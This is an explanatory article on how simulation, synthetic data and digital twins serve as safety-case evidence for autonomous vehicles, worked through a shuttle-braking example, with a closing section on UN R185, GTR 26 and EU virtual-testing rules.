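# Simulation and synthetic data as safety evidence for autonomous systems

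## What simulated evidence is and why safety cases rely on it

In a simulated test of an autonomous system, software replaces some or all of the physical world. The software computes the positions of the road and other traffic, what the vehicle's sensors would detect and how the vehicle would move in response. Developers of self-driving cars, aircraft and trains run these tests alongside physical ones and include the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses its safety case to explain its system, the methods and measures for testing it, and the test results. A simulated result belongs in a safety case only if there is reason to believe it holds in the physical world.

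The running example is an automated shuttle travelling along a town street at 30 km/h. A pedestrian steps out from behind a delivery van parked at the kerb, into the shuttle's path, and the shuttle has to brake in time. Waymo lists pedestrians appearing suddenly from behind a parked car among the situations its fleet meets regularly. But developers cannot stage this a thousand times with a live pedestrian, and if they wait for it to happen in traffic, they cannot control the light, the speed or the distance.

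### The parts of a toolchain

The system under test is the autonomous system, or the part of it, being tested for safety. Here it may be the whole shuttle or only the software that decides when to brake. The toolchain is everything that produces the simulated result. For the shuttle it includes a scenario model, which sets the street, the light and the position of the van; a road-user model, which moves the pedestrian; a sensor model, which computes the output of a camera, radar or lidar (a laser scanner); and a vehicle model, which turns a brake command into deceleration. Other software connects these models and keeps them synchronized. At the end, a pass/fail check compares a measure such as the smallest distance between shuttle and pedestrian with a limit. The European Commission's research service, the JRC, calls the whole assembly a "virtual testing toolchain", and the standards body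 ISO calls it a "virtual test environment".

None of these parts has to copy reality in full. Euro NCAP is the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* lets testers simplify the vehicle's dynamics as long as the characteristics that matter for the scenario remain. It also lets them assume perfect perception, so that the driving function receives the true position of an object in the sensors' range. A test that assumes perfect perception could give good evidence about the shuttle's braking logic, but none about whether its camera detects a person in the shadow of a van.

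How detailed a simulation needs to be depends on the question it is used to answer. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2022), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, give the example of a toolchain with two interchangeable vehicle models, a simple one that treats the car as having a single track and a slower, more complex one with two tracks. The simple model may be adequate for some tests but not others. They write "sufficiently valid" rather than "valid" because a simulation model can only be valid for a particular purpose.

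People often confuse verification with validation. Verification checks whether the programmers implemented a model as specified, while validation compares the model with the physical world. A brake model with every equation coded correctly can pass verification and still assume dry asphalt on a street that is usually wet. Credibility is the justified confidence that a toolchain's results are good enough for one stated use. Rules that the United Nations adopted in 2026 now legally require manufacturers to show this credibility, as UN News (2026) reported.

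*A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing*, by Schütt, Steimle and colleagues, describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a walking speed between 0.5 and 3 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, which a computer needs in order to run it. One logical scenario can produce many concrete ones, since five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 versions of the shuttle's encounter. Steimle and colleagues cite a calculation of 10^31 possible test cases for a single example set of scenarios, which a reduction method cut to about 120 million.

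Developers choose scenarios to fit the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they intend the system to operate in. If the shuttle never runs in snow, its safety case needs no snow scenarios, but it does need evidence that the shuttle stays parked when snow falls.

Tests can also be either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system's inputs are fixed in advance. For example, an engineer plays a recorded video of the pedestrian to the shuttle's detection software and counts the frames in which it detects her. The next frame is the same whatever the software outputs. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the shuttle brakes late, the pedestrian appears larger in the following frames than if it had braked early. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems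 Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, cite experiments in which different inputs caused failures in open-loop and closed-loop tests.

### From model in the loop to vehicle in the loop

Engineers usually bring in the physical parts step by step as the design matures. Four labels are in common use for the stages.

| Set-up | What is real | What the computer supplies | The shuttle test |
|---|---|---|---|
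| Model in the loop (MiL) | Nothing; even the driving logic is a model | Everything | A draft of the braking rule meets a simulated pedestrian before anyone has written the final code |
| Software in the loop (SiL) | The driving software | Sensor inputs, vehicle motion, street and pedestrian | The shuttle's own braking code runs on an office computer or a server |
| Hardware in the loop (HiL) | The software and some physical equipment, such as the onboard computer | The remaining inputs and surroundings | The onboard computer receives simulated sensor signals, so its processing delays are real |
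| Vehicle in the loop (ViL) | The whole vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings | The shuttle drives on an empty track and brakes for a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor inputs |

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" do not specify which components of a test are simulated. They propose recording this separately for six components: the scenario, the other actors, perception, localization (the vehicle's estimate of its own position), actuation (steering, brakes and the resulting motion) and the computer that runs the driving software. This matters for a safety case because two teams can both report a hardware-in-the-loop test of the shuttle when one gave the computer simulated camera images and the other gave it a ready-made list of objects with their positions. Only the team that used images has any evidence about detection, and that evidence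 depends on how good the images were.

### Simulated scenarios, synthetic images and digital twins

People use "simulation" loosely for several products that support different conclusions. A simulated scenario is a sequence of events that ends in an outcome such as a collision or a near miss. For example, a shuttle approaches, a pedestrian steps out, and the shuttle brakes or fails to. A synthetic image is a single sensor observation that a program generated. Developers use thousands of these images to train a detector or to test it in open loop, which produces a detection rate but doesn't simulate braking or collisions.

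A digital twin is a virtual representation of one specific physical system or place, though calling a model a digital twin does not show that it is accurate. For the shuttle, it might be a model of the actual street, with the real kerb heights and the bay where vans park. Some developers build the model once from a survey, while others keep it connected to the physical street or vehicle, with data flowing in one or both directions.

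Learned simulators, which use a trained neural network to generate scenes, sensor data or dynamics, have made synthetic data harder to distinguish from real data. A network can reconstruct the shuttle's street from recorded drives and then render it from a position where no camera stood, and the result may look exactly like a photograph. Lambertenghi and colleagues still class such an observation as synthetic, even where the network learned its appearance from real measurements. That seems right for safety purposes, since no sensor recorded that view.

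### Why driving alone cannot supply the evidence

The outcomes people care about most are rare, which makes it hard to gather enough evidence by driving alone, without simulation. A short calculation shows how much driving a rare outcome requires.

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean record, the values of *p* that one can rule out with 95% confidence are those under which so clean a record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The boundary lies where

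(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that were not observed in a drug trial. The methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds two questions to ask of any count of zero, which apply equally to vehicles: how thoroughly did the researchers look for events, and how many subjects did they follow, for how long?

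Kalra and Paddock applied this to automated driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10^−8 gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

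Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if no deaths occurred. A fleet exactly as safe as the benchmark would have only a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have about a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate when deaths do occur. Estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing (1.96/0.2)^2 ≈ 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 vehicles.

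The human fatality rate used as the benchmark has also fallen, so an autonomous fleet must drive farther without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), from the US transportation research group TRIP, gives rates of 1.38 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, puts the rate at 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the required distance rises to about 294 million miles.

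Fleets have grown enormously since 2016. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. The record is already informative about harms more common than death. Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark for the same areas. It still does not analyse deaths separately, because the mileage is too small for a statistically significant result. The total also combines many software releases, because splitting it would weaken the statistics. Most importantly, a developer gathers miles like these after putting the vehicles on the road, but has to make a persuasive safety case beforehand. If the shuttle's developer changes the braking software next month, the old miles will be evidence about a somewhat different shuttle.

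The calculation can be criticized for assuming an unrealistic degree of ignorance at the start. In the System Safety mailing list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor argued in December 2025 that nobody would develop such a vehicle without precautions that already give some confidence in it, so the better question is how much driving adds to the claims one could make before. This is a fair correction, since the required mileage should be judged alongside everything else a developer knows. But the same contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a run of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one had at the start. Simulation is one of the main sources of that earlier confidence.

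### What simulation offers and what it costs

Simulation lets a developer run the shuttle's encounter thousands of times overnight on many computers at once, varying the pedestrian's distance without putting anyone at risk. Steimle and colleagues add that engineers can start testing before a prototype exists and can reuse their models in later projects. Simulated tests are also far more repeatable than tests in traffic, although some simulators give different results when the same test runs twice.

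Waymo's study of fatal crashes shows why simulated evidence is attractive. Waymo had driven too few miles to analyse deaths, so its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo system into them in simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. No practical amount of driving could have produced that result. But the result depends on the accuracy of the reconstructions and on the assumption that the simulated vehicles sense and move as the physical ones would.

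Simulated evidence supports a safety case only if the simulation matches the real world closely enough. Suppose the developer of an autonomous shuttle draws three million concrete scenarios at random and sees no collision. By the rule of three, the collision probability per scenario in the simulated world is below about one in a million, with 95% confidence. Applying this figure to real streets requires a further inference from model to world, which more runs do not strengthen. If the sensor model is wrong about how quickly the camera detects a half-hidden person, the same error affects every run that includes one.

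The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated or synthetic test and what happens in its physical counterpart. The direct way to measure it is to compare matched pairs, such as a simulated and a physical run, or a synthetic and a real image, of the same situation. A toolchain's validation domain is the range of conditions in which somebody has compared it with physical data. If every matched pair for the shuttle comes from a dry track in daylight, a simulated pass on a wet evening lies outside that domain, even if the rain looks realistic.

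A gap between simulation and reality may not matter if it doesn't change the test's verdict. If it does, it causes either false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, or a false alarm, where it fails in simulation but would pass in reality. As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of a shuttle that is travelling at 30 km/h and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the simulated system takes 0.5 seconds to react, the shuttle needs 11.1 metres to stop and halts just short of the pedestrian. If the physical system takes 0.7 seconds because real images are noisier than simulated ones, the shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h, so the simulated pass gave false confidence. A false alarm would occur if the 0.5-second reaction time were correct but the simulated brakes were too weak, at 4 metres per second squared. The simulated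 shuttle would then need almost 13 metres and hit the pedestrian, while the physical one would stop in time.

False alarms and false confidence both occur in published comparisons of simulators with physical vehicles. False alarms waste engineers' time on defects that exist only in the simulator, and a team that "repairs" one may end up with a shuttle that brakes hard for no reason. False confidence is worse for safety, partly because it can lead to injury and partly because it is harder to discover. When the simulated shuttle hits the pedestrian, engineers check the log, repeat the run on a track and have a good chance of discovering that the brake model was at fault. But nobody re-examines a run in which the shuttle stops in time, because it is one of thousands of passes. To find false confidence, a developer also has to test some of the passing scenarios on the track.

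## Stating what a simulation result is meant to prove

Before running simulated tests, a developer should write down what the results are meant to prove, because the same gap between simulation and reality can be harmless for one purpose and ruinous for another. A team that waits until the tests have passed will be tempted to choose whichever claim the results seem to support.

### Four uses of simulation

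Developers use simulation to find failures, compare software versions, decide whether a system passes or fails, and estimate how often it will fail in operation. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish these uses and point out that each requires different evidence and that different discrepancies may undermine it.

| Use | Question about the shuttle | What the simulator has to get right | What it can get wrong |
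|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Is there an encounter in which the shuttle hits the pedestrian? | Enough of the real failures | Some false alarms; how often each encounter occurs |
| Comparing versions | Does the new braking software stop sooner than the old? | The order of the versions | Errors that affect both versions equally |
| Deciding pass or fail | Does this version stop at least 0.5 metres short? | The verdict, above all near the limit | Errors smaller than the margin |
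| Estimating a failure rate | How many collisions will there be per million encounters? | Verdicts across all conditions of use, and the frequency of each kind of encounter | Only errors that the estimate allows for |

A simulator that models the brakes as slightly too weak can still rank two versions of the braking software correctly, because the error lengthens both stopping distances. The comparison becomes unreliable when an error favours one version. For example, if the developer trained the new version's pedestrian detector on images from the same simulator, the new version may react sooner than the old one in simulation but not on the street.

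For a pass/fail decision, the simulated and physical verdicts have to agree. *Non-deterministic model validation methodology* (2021) tests a validation method this way, with a table counting how often its binary approval decisions match the true ones. *SimVerity* (2026), a study of when AI agents that succeed in simulation also succeed physically, measures agreement one property at a time. This makes sense for vehicles too, because a simulator can be right about whether a shuttle stops but wrong about how hard the stop throws passengers forward.

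A claim about a failure rate also requires a representative sample of encounters. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, give the example of a target of one failure in 20,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without a failure. Those hours have to match the way customers drive, because motorway hours are not evidence of how the system performs at town junctions.

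A simulator that is good at finding failures may be useless for estimating their rate. Suppose the shuttle would hit the pedestrian in 100 of 100,000 representative encounters, and the simulator reproduces 40 of those collisions and adds 20 false alarms. Two thirds of the failures it produces are real, so it is very useful for finding faults. The engineers fix them all, simulate 100,000 new encounters and see no collisions. By the rule of three, the collision rate in simulation is now below 3 in 100,000. The rate on the street is still about 60 in 100,000, twenty times that bound, because the simulator cannot reproduce the remaining collisions.

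### The inference from simulator to street

The argument that carries a pass from the simulator to the street has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system passed the test in simulation.
2. The simulator represents reality for this property, in these conditions, to this accuracy.
3. Therefore the system would pass the test in reality.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise, and a statement such as "we validated the simulator" omits the property and conditions that the premise covers. For the shuttle, the property might be clearance, the distance between the stopped shuttle and the pedestrian's path. The conditions might be a dry street in daylight, at speeds up to 30 km/h.

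The required accuracy follows from the margin. Let *c* be the clearance in simulation, *L* the smallest acceptable clearance, and *e* the most by which the toolchain could overstate clearance. The pass carries over if

*c* − *e* ≥ *L*.

In the earlier example the shuttle needed 11.1 metres to stop and the pedestrian was 12 metres ahead, so *c* is 0.9 metres. If *L* is 0.5 metres, the toolchain may overstate clearance by at most 0.4 metres. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers that distance in about 0.05 seconds, so a simulated reaction that is 0.05 seconds too fast uses up the whole allowance even if the brake model is perfect. A developer can do this calculation by hand before running any simulation to find how accurate the sensor model has to be. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the verdict may have to remain unresolved where plausible errors could change it. The developer can then test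 on a track, or make the shuttle pass parked vans more slowly to increase the margin.

The survey *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) reports a proposal to replace the second premise with two questions that researchers can answer separately. The first is how perception performs on synthetic scenes compared with natural ones, and the second is how the effect of the controller's actions in the simulator compares with their real effect. For the shuttle, camera tests would answer the first and brake tests the second. But Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* that tolerable errors in the parts of a simulation can add up to an intolerable one in the whole. If the simulated camera is 0.04 seconds too fast, the simulated shuttle gains 0.33 metres of clearance. If the simulated brakes are also 0.1 metres per second squared too strong, it gains another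 0.14. Either error alone fits within the 0.4 metres, but together they add up to 0.47.

Even if the simulator were perfectly accurate, the safety argument would still rest on other premises, such as that the scenarios cover the encounters the shuttle will meet. The German research project VVM, which developed safety-assurance methods for automated driving in towns, treats this as a claim that needs its own argument. Its position paper (VV Methods, 2024) supports the claim with a method for describing the operational design domain, a formal proof that the resulting model is sufficiently complete, and a check during validation that no unknown scenario turns up. The check against real traffic probably deserves the most weight, because a proof about the model cannot reveal scenarios its builders never thought of.

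The pass/fail check is another premise. In *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues compared simulated and track tests of emergency braking and similar functions in trucks. They treat two runs as equivalent only if every pass/fail criterion gives the same result and the vehicles and other road users moved in similar ways. Matching pass/fail results alone can mislead. For example, a simulated shuttle may miss a pedestrian because it braked, while the physical shuttle misses the test dummy because the dummy started late.

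The argument also assumes that the deployed software is the same as the software tested. Retraining the detector, changing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle can each affect which discrepancies matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend working out which claims a change affects, rather than reusing all the old evidence or repeating all of it.

### The shuttle's argument as a tree

Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York and has its authoritative definition in SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021). *SmartGSN* (2024) describes the main shapes. A rectangle is a goal, meaning a claim; a parallelogram is a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it; and a circle is a solution, meaning an item of evidence. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption. Written as a list, the shuttle's tree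 might look like this:

- Goal 1 (claim): Release 4.2 of the driving software stops the shuttle at least 0.5 metres short of the path of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.
  - Context: a dry street in daylight, shuttle speeds up to 30 km/h, and a pedestrian who becomes visible at least 12 metres ahead.
  - Assumption A1: maintenance keeps every shuttle's brakes capable of 5 metres per second squared.
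  - Assumption A2: another part of the safety case deals with pedestrians who appear closer than 12 metres.
  - Strategy (argument): infer the physical result from the simulated one.
    - Goal 2: the smallest clearance in simulation was 0.9 metres. Solution (evidence): the logs of all runs.
    - Goal 3: in these conditions the toolchain overstates clearance by at most 0.4 metres. Solution: matched pairs from a test track.
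    - Goal 4: the scenarios cover the encounters that Goal 1 describes. Solution: a comparison with recordings from the shuttle's streets.
    - Goal 5: the pass/fail check measures clearance correctly. Solution: trial runs with known outcomes.
    - Goal 6: Release 4.2 behaves on the shuttle's own computer as it did in simulation. Solution: software checksums and hardware-in-the-loop timing tests.

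Assumption A2 is easy to overlook. Braking alone from 30 km/h takes almost 7 metres, so no software could stop the shuttle in time for a pedestrian who appears 6 metres ahead. Somebody has to show that the shuttle slows down beside parked vans. A safety case for the whole vehicle, such as the one the UL 4600 standard calls for, would include that argument.

Goal 3 will probably support many other claims as well. GSN lets engineers argue it once in a separate module and refer to it through an "away goal". The *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) mentions using away goals to argue that a simulation tool models the environment adequately. However, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and a well-structured argument can still rest on three worthless track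 tests.

### Defeaters and the evidence that answers them

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it looks sound. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), the computer scientist John Rushby holds that an argument is compelling only if it is indefeasible, meaning roughly that no new information would overturn it. Nobody can guarantee this for an autonomous system on a crowded street, but looking for defeaters before testing begins shows which evidence to collect.

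| Defeater | Goal under attack | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The real camera detects a half-hidden person later than the simulated one | 3 | Matched pairs with a dummy emerging from behind a van, comparing the moment of first detection for light and dark clothing |
| A full shuttle brakes less sharply than the simulated one | 3 | Track stops with the shuttle empty and fully loaded |
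| Two errors cancelled out on the track, such as a late detection and overly strong brakes | 3 | Separate comparisons of reaction time and deceleration, at several speeds |
| No scenario includes a child shorter than the van's bonnet, or a person who turns back | 4 | A search of street recordings and crash reports for encounters that fit no scenario |
| The check measures from the roof sensor and not from the front bumper | 5 | Simulated near misses and collisions with clearances that engineers have worked out by hand |
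| The onboard computer is slower than the server that ran the tests | 6 | Hardware-in-the-loop runs under the heaviest expected computing load |

Some answers will uncover further defeaters. For example, if engineers tuned the camera model on the same track recordings that they then offer as matched pairs, the agreement is circular. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and others, 2021), a report for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, contains reusable templates for defeaters and for confidence in evidence.

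### Published argument patterns

An argument pattern is a template with blanks that a developer fills in for a particular system. *Potential and Challenges of Assurance Cases for Simulation Validation* (Wilsdorf, Zschaler and colleagues, 2024) offers 13 patterns for simulation studies. They cover the research question, the requirements, the inputs, the simplifications, the model and the design of the experiments. To defend a simplification, for example, a team can cite experts, run experiments that measure its effect, or point to earlier studies that validated it. The shuttle's developer could use this pattern to defend the simplification that a pedestrian walks at constant speed.

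Wilsdorf and colleagues' worked example concerns how receptors enter a cell, so the patterns are still unproven for vehicles. They concede that the arguments take considerable effort to write, that a strict hierarchy makes cross-references awkward, and that a finished tree doesn't show how the model changed over time. That missing history matters for a shuttle with monthly software releases.

The VVM project worked on driving directly, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Joint project on verification and validation methods completed* reports that its safety argument used GSN tools. In *Application of SET Level results in the VVMethods Project*, Galbas, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) start from the claims and derive the simulation's aim, its environment, the metrics and the requirements for each model. One of their examples, similar to the shuttle's encounter, is occlusion, in which one object hides another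 from view. They express it as a logical scenario in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and can then calculate how much occlusion raises the risk to the people involved and how much of the measured risk it accounts for.

The same project used scores to decide which physical effects a sensor model should include. A sensor expert rates how often an effect occurs in the operational design domain, and an expert on the system under test rates how much harm it does, each from 1 to 10. The two scores are then added. In the sample entries for objects that a lidar misses, weak reflection from parts of the object scores 9 for frequency and 4 for harm, while absorption by particles in the air scores 8 and 9. Absorption therefore ranks higher, 17 to 13, although it is slightly less common. The scores are expert opinion, but they let a reviewer see why a developer left an effect out and challenge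 that reason.

### Extending a result beyond the validation domain

Matched pairs never cover every condition in which a developer wants to use a simulator. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) proposes writing each model's validation domain as a formal contract, which makes it easier to see when a planned test falls outside that domain and needs an extra argument.

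The best of these arguments come from physics, when the mechanism is well understood. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so track stops at 20 and 30 km/h are decent evidence about stops at 35 km/h. The argument fails when a different mechanism takes over. On dry asphalt the brakes limit the shuttle's deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, but on wet leaves with a friction coefficient of 0.3 the tyres limit it to about 2.9. The shuttle then needs 16 metres to stop instead of 11.1. A brake model that always uses 5 would agree with every dry test but badly underestimate the stopping distance on wet leaves.

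A developer can also argue from monotonic behaviour, meaning that a result only gets worse as a condition gets harder. If clearance always shrinks as speed rises, a well-supported pass at 30 km/h also covers 20 km/h. This assumption is often reasonable for brakes but much less so for perception. A slow pedestrian gives the shuttle more time, yet radar software that filters out stationary objects might ignore somebody shuffling at 0.5 metres per second. More light helps a camera until the sun shines into the lens. A few physical tests in the middle of the range can expose such reversals, but they cannot rule them all out.

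Sensitivity analysis measures how much an output changes when an input changes. For the shuttle, clearance is

*c* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*),

where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian, *v* the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. At 30 km/h, an extra tenth of a second of reaction time costs 0.83 metres, while a loss of 0.1 metres per second squared in braking costs only 0.14. If an untested condition affects only inputs that barely matter, the result may well survive it.

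The figures above are local, meaning they hold near one operating point. If the deceleration drops from 5 to 3, a straight-line estimate puts the shuttle 1.9 metres past the pedestrian's path, but the formula gives 3.7. Global methods vary the inputs over their whole range, so they handle such curves better, but they need more runs. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer runs because it tests inputs in groups, but it works only if the response is nearly linear and engineers already know whether each input helps or hurts. They also require every input to stay within its model's validation domain, which limits the use of sensitivity analysis for extrapolation. The analysis can show that a verdict would hold under a larger error, but not how large the error is. It also cannot detect an influence that the model omits. If the simulator does not model raindrops on the lens,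 varying its rainfall setting will not show how they affect the camera.

*Statistical Validation Framework for Automotive Vehicle Simulations Using Uncertainty Learning* describes a method that learns the simulator's error from points in the validation domain and predicts it for the conditions where the simulator will be used. This makes the extrapolation explicit and includes it in the uncertainty, but the prediction still assumes that the error follows the same pattern outside the domain.

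### Whether simulation can carry a release decision

Some engineers would use simulation only to find faults and would base the decision to release a vehicle on physical tests. They worry about false confidence, which more simulated passes do not reduce. Experts at a workshop came close to this position (*Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, 2023). They saw simulation as a starting point where real data on rare events is missing, but thought formal verification and validation should continue to rely on real-world data. They also saw a strong need for ways to validate synthetic data before anyone uses it to claim coverage of the most severe cases.

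Others, including Topan and colleagues, think the release decision has to rest partly on simulation because no fleet can drive far enough beforehand. VV Methods calls virtualization "mandatory" and moves tests into simulation wherever possible, using a limited number of track and road tests to confirm the results. NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because it sells simulation tools, but the mileage calculation gives the same result whoever does it.

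Topan and colleagues test the simulator by replaying a recorded drive through it with the same vehicle build, software version and sensor inputs. They treat any divergence from what happened on the road as a measure of the gap between simulation and reality. They also choose the type of simulation to suit the claim. To find out whether a car brakes for obstacles that do not exist, they replay recorded sensor data in open loop, which takes few resources and is sufficient because the false trigger is itself the failure. For turns across traffic, they require a closed loop with realistic sensor data. The check against recorded drives is useful but narrow, because it covers only those drives and cannot show how the simulator behaves once the vehicle takes a different path.

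In practice, it is hard to use simulation only to find faults. A developer who simulates a million encounters, finds no remaining failures and tests forty of them on a track before release is relying on the simulated results for the other 999,960, even if the developer leaves this out of the safety case. It seems better to state that reliance so reviewers can challenge its premises. For a narrow claim, such as the shuttle's stop on a dry street, a developer could realistically defend every premise with a few weeks of track tests. A claim about the shuttle's collision rate across a whole town in all weather would need far more physical evidence.

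## What regulations and standards require of a simulator

The shuttle's developer has worked out that the toolchain may overstate clearance by at most 0.4 metres. Whether anyone outside the company checks that figure depends on where the shuttle will run. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A testing organisation appointed by the authority, called a technical service, usually does much of the examining. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates if a defect appears later. Standards bodies such as ISO and UL also publish documents, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires developers to follow them.

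### Which rules apply, and from when

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, voted for two texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty that also suits countries without type approval, including the United States. GTR 26 received twelve votes in favour and three abstentions, according to the session reports in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Canada's delegate said the aim was to have the same technical requirements under both treaties.

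In early December 2026, R185 does not yet bind any manufacturer. Under the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July, R185 will be adopted and enter into force about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months of the notice. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, also gives January 2027, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" after the vote. The UN took about a month after the vote to send the notice, which may explain the UN News forecast.

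GTR 26 has no equivalent date. It entered the treaty's global registry on the day of the vote, but that alone places no duty on manufacturers. Each member then starts its own process for bringing some or all of the text into national law, and a member that cannot do so gives its reason in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China's delegate told the UN working group that China's regulation builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

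An assessor who wants to question a simulator today therefore has to rely on older rules. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU and would cover the shuttle. Its recitals, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, say that one of its purposes is to set criteria for judging "validation results from virtual toolchains". UN Regulation No. 171, which covers cars in which the driver remains responsible, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that the UN regulations on emergency braking (R152) and automated lane keeping (R157) also accept virtual tests. All three UN regulations accept these tests only if the manufacturer has validated the results against physical tests.

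### The UN's multi-pillar method and the EU regulation

The credibility provisions in these texts all come from the UN's multi-pillar method, which combines virtual, track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch, so that one pillar can make up for the weaknesses of another. For example, a track test of the shuttle uses real brakes but only a few pedestrian dummies, while a simulation has to model the brakes but can include thousands of pedestrians. Siemens summarizes the method's credibility framework as covering the models, the simulation environment and how a company manages both.

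The EU regulation made this approach law in 2022, four years before the vote on R185. It lists five properties that make a toolchain credible:

- Capability: what the toolchain can do, and the risks of relying on it.
- Accuracy: how closely its results match physical data.
- Correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are.
- Usability: what training and experience its users need.
- Fitness for purpose: how well it suits the operational design domain and the planned assessment.

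A manufacturer supports these with records of software releases, the team's experience, the origin of the data, verification, validation and the remaining uncertainty. Each record can expose a fault that a good match on the track would hide. If the shuttle's developer ran the matched pairs with version 7 of the camera model and the million simulated encounters with version 8, only the release records would reveal it. Crash engineers use much the same headings. SVS FEM's *Simulation Credibility* (2026), a set of conference slides, lists release management, team experience, data pedigree, assumptions and scope among its criteria, on a scale from 0 to 4.

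Barbedienne and colleagues call the EU rules a useful baseline, but "general and qualitative" and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. They also object that the EU rules and the four other frameworks they reviewed were designed for standalone models. An assessor using such a framework could accept the shuttle's camera and brake errors because each was tolerable alone, even though the two together were not. Under the UN guidelines, manufacturers should validate the integrated toolchain as well as its parts, but the guidelines include no method for combining the errors of the parts.

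In July 2024, a UN working group received a proposal to turn the guidelines into draft legal provisions on virtual testing (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2024). The provisions were meant for both texts that became R185 and GTR 26.

### What R185 and GTR 26 require of a toolchain

The simulation provisions are in section 5.2.1 of GTR 26 and section 7.2.1 of R185. WP.29 adopted GTR 26 together with a late amendment that inserted paragraph 5.2.1.8.1. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this paragraph requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

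London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* lists the other documents that the draft GTR required. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and benefits from stricter rules, but the list is specific enough to apply to the shuttle.

| What the manufacturer documents | What this could mean for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Scope | Stops for pedestrians on dry streets in daylight, at up to 30 km/h |
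| Limitations | The camera model leaves out raindrops on the lens |
| Assumptions | Pedestrians walk at a constant speed |
| Sources of uncertainty | Tyre grip, brake wear and the moment of first detection |
| Numerical error | The simulator updates every 0.02 seconds, in which the shuttle travels 0.17 metres |
| Validation results | Matched pairs from the track, compared by clearance |
| Discrepancies | Why the physical shuttle stopped later than the simulated one in four of the forty runs |

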